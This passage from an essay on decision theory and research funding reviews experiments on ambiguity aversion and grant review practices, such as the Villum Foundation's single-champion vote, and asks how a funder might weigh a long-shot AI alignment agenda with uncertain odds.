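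The last row is the best comparison for a funder who regards money spent on failed research as a loss. In that row, participants favoured the unknown odds in both the first choice and the list. The results for a small chance of losing €20 fit the expected pattern less well, since participants as a whole chose the unknown bag when the pattern predicts they would avoid it. Kocher and colleagues also found no significant correlation between attitudes to ambiguity and risk, which supports Buchak's decision to treat the two as independent. Their published version, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018), also reports mostly neutrality or ambiguity seeking for losses or lower chances.

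Larger studies do not settle how people treat unlikely gains. In *Off the charts*, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion for gains in every country, but this result is about gains in general. In an experiment with two-coloured urns, *Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity* (2024), people disliked high ambiguity more than low ambiguity, and many liked a small amount of it. A range of 0.1 to 10 percent is hard to classify as high or low ambiguity, because it spans a factor of a hundred but fewer than ten percentage points.

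Ten percent is also the top of the range in the standard example. An experiment at that level cannot show how people would react if the chance might be one in a thousand.

### Why the urn gives a poor estimate of the optimism weight

The price someone puts on a bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn implies an optimism weight, but the results from the two bags suggest that the same weight would not apply to long odds.

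Suppose a person thinks any mix of colours is possible. The chance of drawing the chosen colour then ranges from 0 to 100 percent, whether the bag can hold two colours or ten. Someone with an optimism weight of 30 percent would value either bag like a known 30 percent chance of winning. But someone neutral about ambiguity would value the two-colour bag like a 50 percent chance and the ten-colour bag like a 10 percent chance. To fit both answers, the optimism weight would have to fall from 50 percent to 10 percent.

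A fixed weight could still work if people use narrower ranges for the ten-colour bag. Someone who thinks no colour makes up more than 20 percent of the chips, and who has an optimism weight of 50 percent, would value the bag the same as a known 10 percent chance. Someone with a wider range and a lower weight could make the same choices, so we cannot tell the two people apart from their choices alone.

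Γ-maximin describes the typical participant's choices poorly unless the range is very narrow. If the chance of winning could be zero, someone following the rule would choose even the bag with a known 1 percent chance. A simpler explanation is that most participants gave every colour the same credence, since nothing distinguished one from another, and then maximised expected value. A funder can't derive a probability this way for a new alignment agenda, because it has no set of interchangeable outcomes.

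### Ambiguity as an excuse

Self-interest can also affect choices about charity, because a person who would rather keep the money may find unknown odds convenient. Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, studied this with a dictator game, in which one participant decides how much another receives. The dictator could divide the money roughly equally or choose a less generous split that also made the other person's payment depend on a lottery.

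Dictators chose the unfair division more often when the lottery's odds were ambiguous than when they were known to be 50 percent, although the actual distribution of outcomes was the same. They also overestimated what the ambiguous lottery was worth to the other person. In an earlier version, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (2005), Haisley and Weber report that this bias persisted even when dictators earned money for accurate estimates.

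Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, tested whether people use the opposite excuse, that a donation with uncertain effects is not worth making. They had 200 people in France each choose one of three well-known charities, and analysed the answers of 178. To measure generosity, they found the size of donation that each person valued as much as receiving €10, which averaged €24.60.

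Participants then valued lotteries that paid either €10 to themselves or the equivalent donation to the charity. The chance of winning was a known 50 percent, somewhere between 25 and 75 percent, or completely unknown. Participants compared each lottery with sure amounts of money that went either to themselves or to the charity. If they treated uncertainty the same way in both cases, each lottery should have been worth the same share of its prize, whoever received the sure amount.

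| Who could win the lottery | Who received the sure amount | Value with known odds | Value with ambiguous odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Charity | 45.2 percent | 39.7 percent |
| Charity | Participant | 36.1 percent | 32.8 percent |
| Participant | Participant | 47.0 percent | 43.0 percent |
| Participant | Charity | 75.3 percent | 72.8 percent |

Participants valued the charity's lottery less when rejecting it meant more money for themselves, by about 9 percentage points with known odds and 7 with ambiguous odds. They also valued their own lottery more when the alternative was a sure donation, by 28 points with known odds and 30 with ambiguous odds. People thus used uncertainty as an excuse to give less, but no more so when the odds were ambiguous than when they were known.

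The evidence about the charity's lottery is weaker than it looks. For 71 of the 178 participants, even a €30 donation was not worth giving up €10. Garcia and colleagues had to treat a €30 donation as equivalent to €10 for these participants, which understates the donation they would have required and makes excuses look more common. Without them, the differences for the charity's lottery shrink to 2.6 and 1.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero, but the evidence of excuses remains when the lottery pays the participant.

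The first row of the table is closest to the situation of a foundation that has to give its money away, because the charity benefits either way. Ambiguity still reduced the lottery's value from 45.2 to 39.7 percent of the prize, so a dislike of unknown odds can affect giving even when the giver has no wish to keep the money. However, all these lotteries had odds centred on 50 percent, where people usually avoid ambiguity even when the money is for themselves.

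The two experiments also had different results on whether ambiguity encourages selfishness more than risk does. Garcia and colleagues suggest that Haisley and Weber's dictators may have remembered their decisions in a self-serving way when they estimated the lottery's value. They also cite a 2017 study by Cettolin and colleagues, in which dictators behaved similarly under risk and ambiguity.

In Haisley and Weber's experiment, the extra unfairness disappeared when dictators were bound by the attitude to ambiguity they had shown before they had anything to gain from it. This still gives funders a further reason to choose their decision rule before reading any proposals.

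### What reviewers are asked

Research agencies usually ask outside experts to score proposals, but the scores may not show how likely the experts think success is. Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health grade a proposal on five criteria and then give an overall score, weighing the criteria as they see fit. Franzoni and Stephan (2021) point out in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* that the agency does not ask for a probability of success. A reviewer who thinks a project will probably fail can therefore score it poorly without considering how valuable success would be.

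One proposal is to have reviewers estimate value and probability separately. A reviewer would rate the main result's value from 0 to 100, estimate the probability of getting that result, and do the same for a likely by-product, such as a new research tool. For experimental work, the reviewer would multiply the probability that the method works by the probability that the effect exists. If the method has a 20 percent chance of working and there is a 50 percent chance that the effect exists, the project has a 10 percent chance of finding it.

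Their printed formula for combining two results needs correcting because it double-counts the case in which both occur. Suppose the main result has a 10 percent chance and is worth 80 points, and the by-product has a 50 percent chance and is worth 20 points. The expected value is 8 + 10 = 18 points, but the formula adds (80 + 20) × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 more and gives 23. The error would favour proposals that list a by-product.

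Franzoni and Stephan accept that a single probability is not always enough. They compare a proposal whose method has worked about 20 percent of the time with one whose chance of success the reviewer has guessed to be 20 percent. Both would get the same score, but Franzoni and Stephan expect most people to prefer the first. That preference is less certain when the odds are long, since Kocher and colleagues found no ambiguity aversion when the chance of a gain was about 10 percent.

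They recommend asking reviewers how well they know the subject before they score a proposal, and handling separately any proposal that nobody is qualified to judge:

- If its value is clear but its odds are not, the funder can pay in stages and continue only if the project reaches a milestone.
- If its odds are clear but its value is not, the funder can pay for a preliminary exploration and then assess the project again.
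- If neither is clear, the funder can give universities or institutes general funding to spend on open-ended work.

The standard example belongs to the first group. So does IceCube, a detector for particles called neutrinos that scientists built into the ice at the South Pole. Its value was easy to see, but nobody knew whether the method would work. The original proposal assumed the ice would be free of bubbles at a depth of about 500 metres, but the bubbles extended about 1,000 metres deeper. The US National Science Foundation provided a small grant to find out whether drilling was feasible.

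Franzoni and Stephan describe both their scoring method and these remedies as untested hypotheses. There is better evidence that the existing system is biased against risky research. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers review empirical work suggesting this bias. *Assessment of grant peer reviewers tolerance for risk in research proposals* found that judgements of risk dominated reviewers' evaluations, although the study did not use actual grant proposals. Discussion among reviewers may add to this bias. Franzoni and Stephan cite experiments by Lane and colleagues in which reviewers' scores responded strongly to colleagues' negative opinions but not to positive ones.

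### When reviewers disagree

A funder who averages reviewers' scores can miss a promising long shot that averaging their probabilities would favour. In this invented case, success is worth 1,000 units, as in the standard example, and three reviewers also grade each proposal from 1 to 9, with 9 the best.

| Proposal | Estimated chances | Expected values | Average expected value | Grades | Average grade |
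|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 0.1, 0.5 and 10 percent | 1, 5 and 100 units | 35.3 units | 2, 4 and 9 | 5 |
| Agreed | 1.2 percent from each | 12 units from each | 12 units | 6, 6 and 6 | 6 |

The contested proposal has almost three times the average expected value of the agreed proposal but a lower average grade. Its enthusiastic reviewer thinks it is worth more than eight times as much, but can give it a grade only one and a half times as high.

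Scientists seem willing to support contested projects. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked a large sample of active biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical projects with different sets of review scores. The researchers systematically preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed more. This preference was stronger among those with the most expertise on a proposal, and tighter budgets weakened it but did not eliminate it.

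Carson and colleagues estimate that accounting for scientists' preference for contested projects would change the decision for about 10 percent of projects near the funding threshold. Their experiment measured what scientists want to fund, so it cannot show that contested projects produce better research.

### One champion or a unanimous panel

Some funders let a single enthusiastic reviewer secure a grant. The Danish Villum Foundation does this in Villum Experiment, a programme for unorthodox research. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), three members of a 21-person international panel independently rate each application without knowing who wrote it. Each reviewer may also cast one decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund every application that gets such a vote, but may disqualify an applicant after checking their CV. The programme's 2022 review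 sheet reserves the vote for truly extraordinary proposals and requires a written comment.

In a simple version of the champion rule, each reviewer judges by expected value and one favourable opinion is enough. If the safe option is worth 10 units, the funder supports the agenda whenever its expected value is above 10 at the highest estimate of success, which resembles using an optimism weight of 100 percent. A panel that requires unanimity supports the agenda only if its expected value is above 10 at the lowest estimate, as under Γ-maximin. With estimates from 0.1 to 10 percent, a champion can secure the grant if success is worth more than 100 units, while a unanimous panel requires more than 10,000.

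Maximality also permits either funding or rejecting an agenda that falls between these borders. A champion rule therefore funds every agenda in this disputed zone, while a unanimity rule funds none.

Requiring unanimity is not equivalent to Γ-maximin when both options are uncertain. Suppose one reviewer values agenda A at 5 units and agenda B at 4, while another values A at 20 and B at 100. Γ-maximin selects A because its lowest value is 5 and B's is 4. A panel that requires unanimity cannot choose between them, so it needs a default, such as continuing whatever it already funds.

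Panel size also affects the outcome of these procedures, although it is not evidence about an agenda's merits. If each reviewer independently has a 20 percent chance of favouring a proposal, the chance that at least one favours it is 49 percent with three reviewers and 99 percent with 21. Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the panel grows. Villum limits the effect by giving each reviewer only one decisive vote. This also forces reviewers to compare proposals, because someone who thinks five are worth funding must choose the most deserving.

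The timing of the vote matters too. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, distinguishes between votes that reviewers cast before hearing the rest of the panel's views and votes they cast during or after the discussion. An early vote is less exposed to group pressure, but the reviewer may use it on a proposal that would have been funded anyway. A later vote can save a proposal that the panel is about to reject, if the reviewer is still willing to support it after hearing the criticism.

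Villum first awarded these grants in 2017. It also funded a study of their effects by CFA, a research centre at Aarhus University, which describes the project in *A study of the influence of blind peer review*. Feliciani expects it to take many years to measure the effect of decisive votes, because few projects win funding only because of them. Long odds make this harder, since even if 20 such projects each had a 5 percent chance of a breakthrough, there would be a 36 percent chance that none succeeded. In the meantime, a funder can check whether reviewers use their votes and whether they use them on proposals that the panel would otherwise have rejected.

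### What behaviour can show about the rules

A funder's grants rarely reveal which decision rule it follows. A foundation that supports the agenda in the standard example might be using minimax regret, an optimism weight above 9 percent, or a single probability above 1 percent. It might also be using maximality, which permits either choice. A rejection is just as hard to interpret, because the foundation may think that success is worth less than 1,000 units. To identify an alignment funder's rule, an outsider would need to know its range of odds, its estimate of what success is worth, and the options it turned down. Even a procedure that resembles a rule doesn't show that the funder accepts that rule, since a procedure like Villum's decisive vote may just be a way to find unusual ideas.

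The case for ambiguity aversion often starts from the choices people find natural in Ellsberg's examples, and experiments can test what people find natural. If people stop avoiding unknown odds when a gain is unlikely, a defender of Γ-maximin cannot assume that the intuition about even odds extends to speculative research. But the results don't justify optimism either. Kocher and colleagues' participants also overweighted small probabilities that they knew exactly, so a liking for unknown long odds could be part of a more general mistake.

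Even at moderate odds, people may avoid the unknown urn for reasons other than a dislike of ambiguity. In typical experiments, somebody else knows what that urn contains. The economist Daniel Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, found that people preferred the ambiguous bet once he removed this disadvantage. His finding supports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's suggestion that people avoid unknown odds out of a habit of not betting against those who know more. In *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, Whelan (2025) reopens the separate question of whether ordinary risk aversion could explain Ellsberg's results.

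A funder who is wary because applicants know more than the funder does can ask for the results of failed experiments or consult a rival research group. If the applicant was hiding nothing, the funder no longer has that reason for caution, even if the chance of success is still somewhere between 0.1 and 10 percent.
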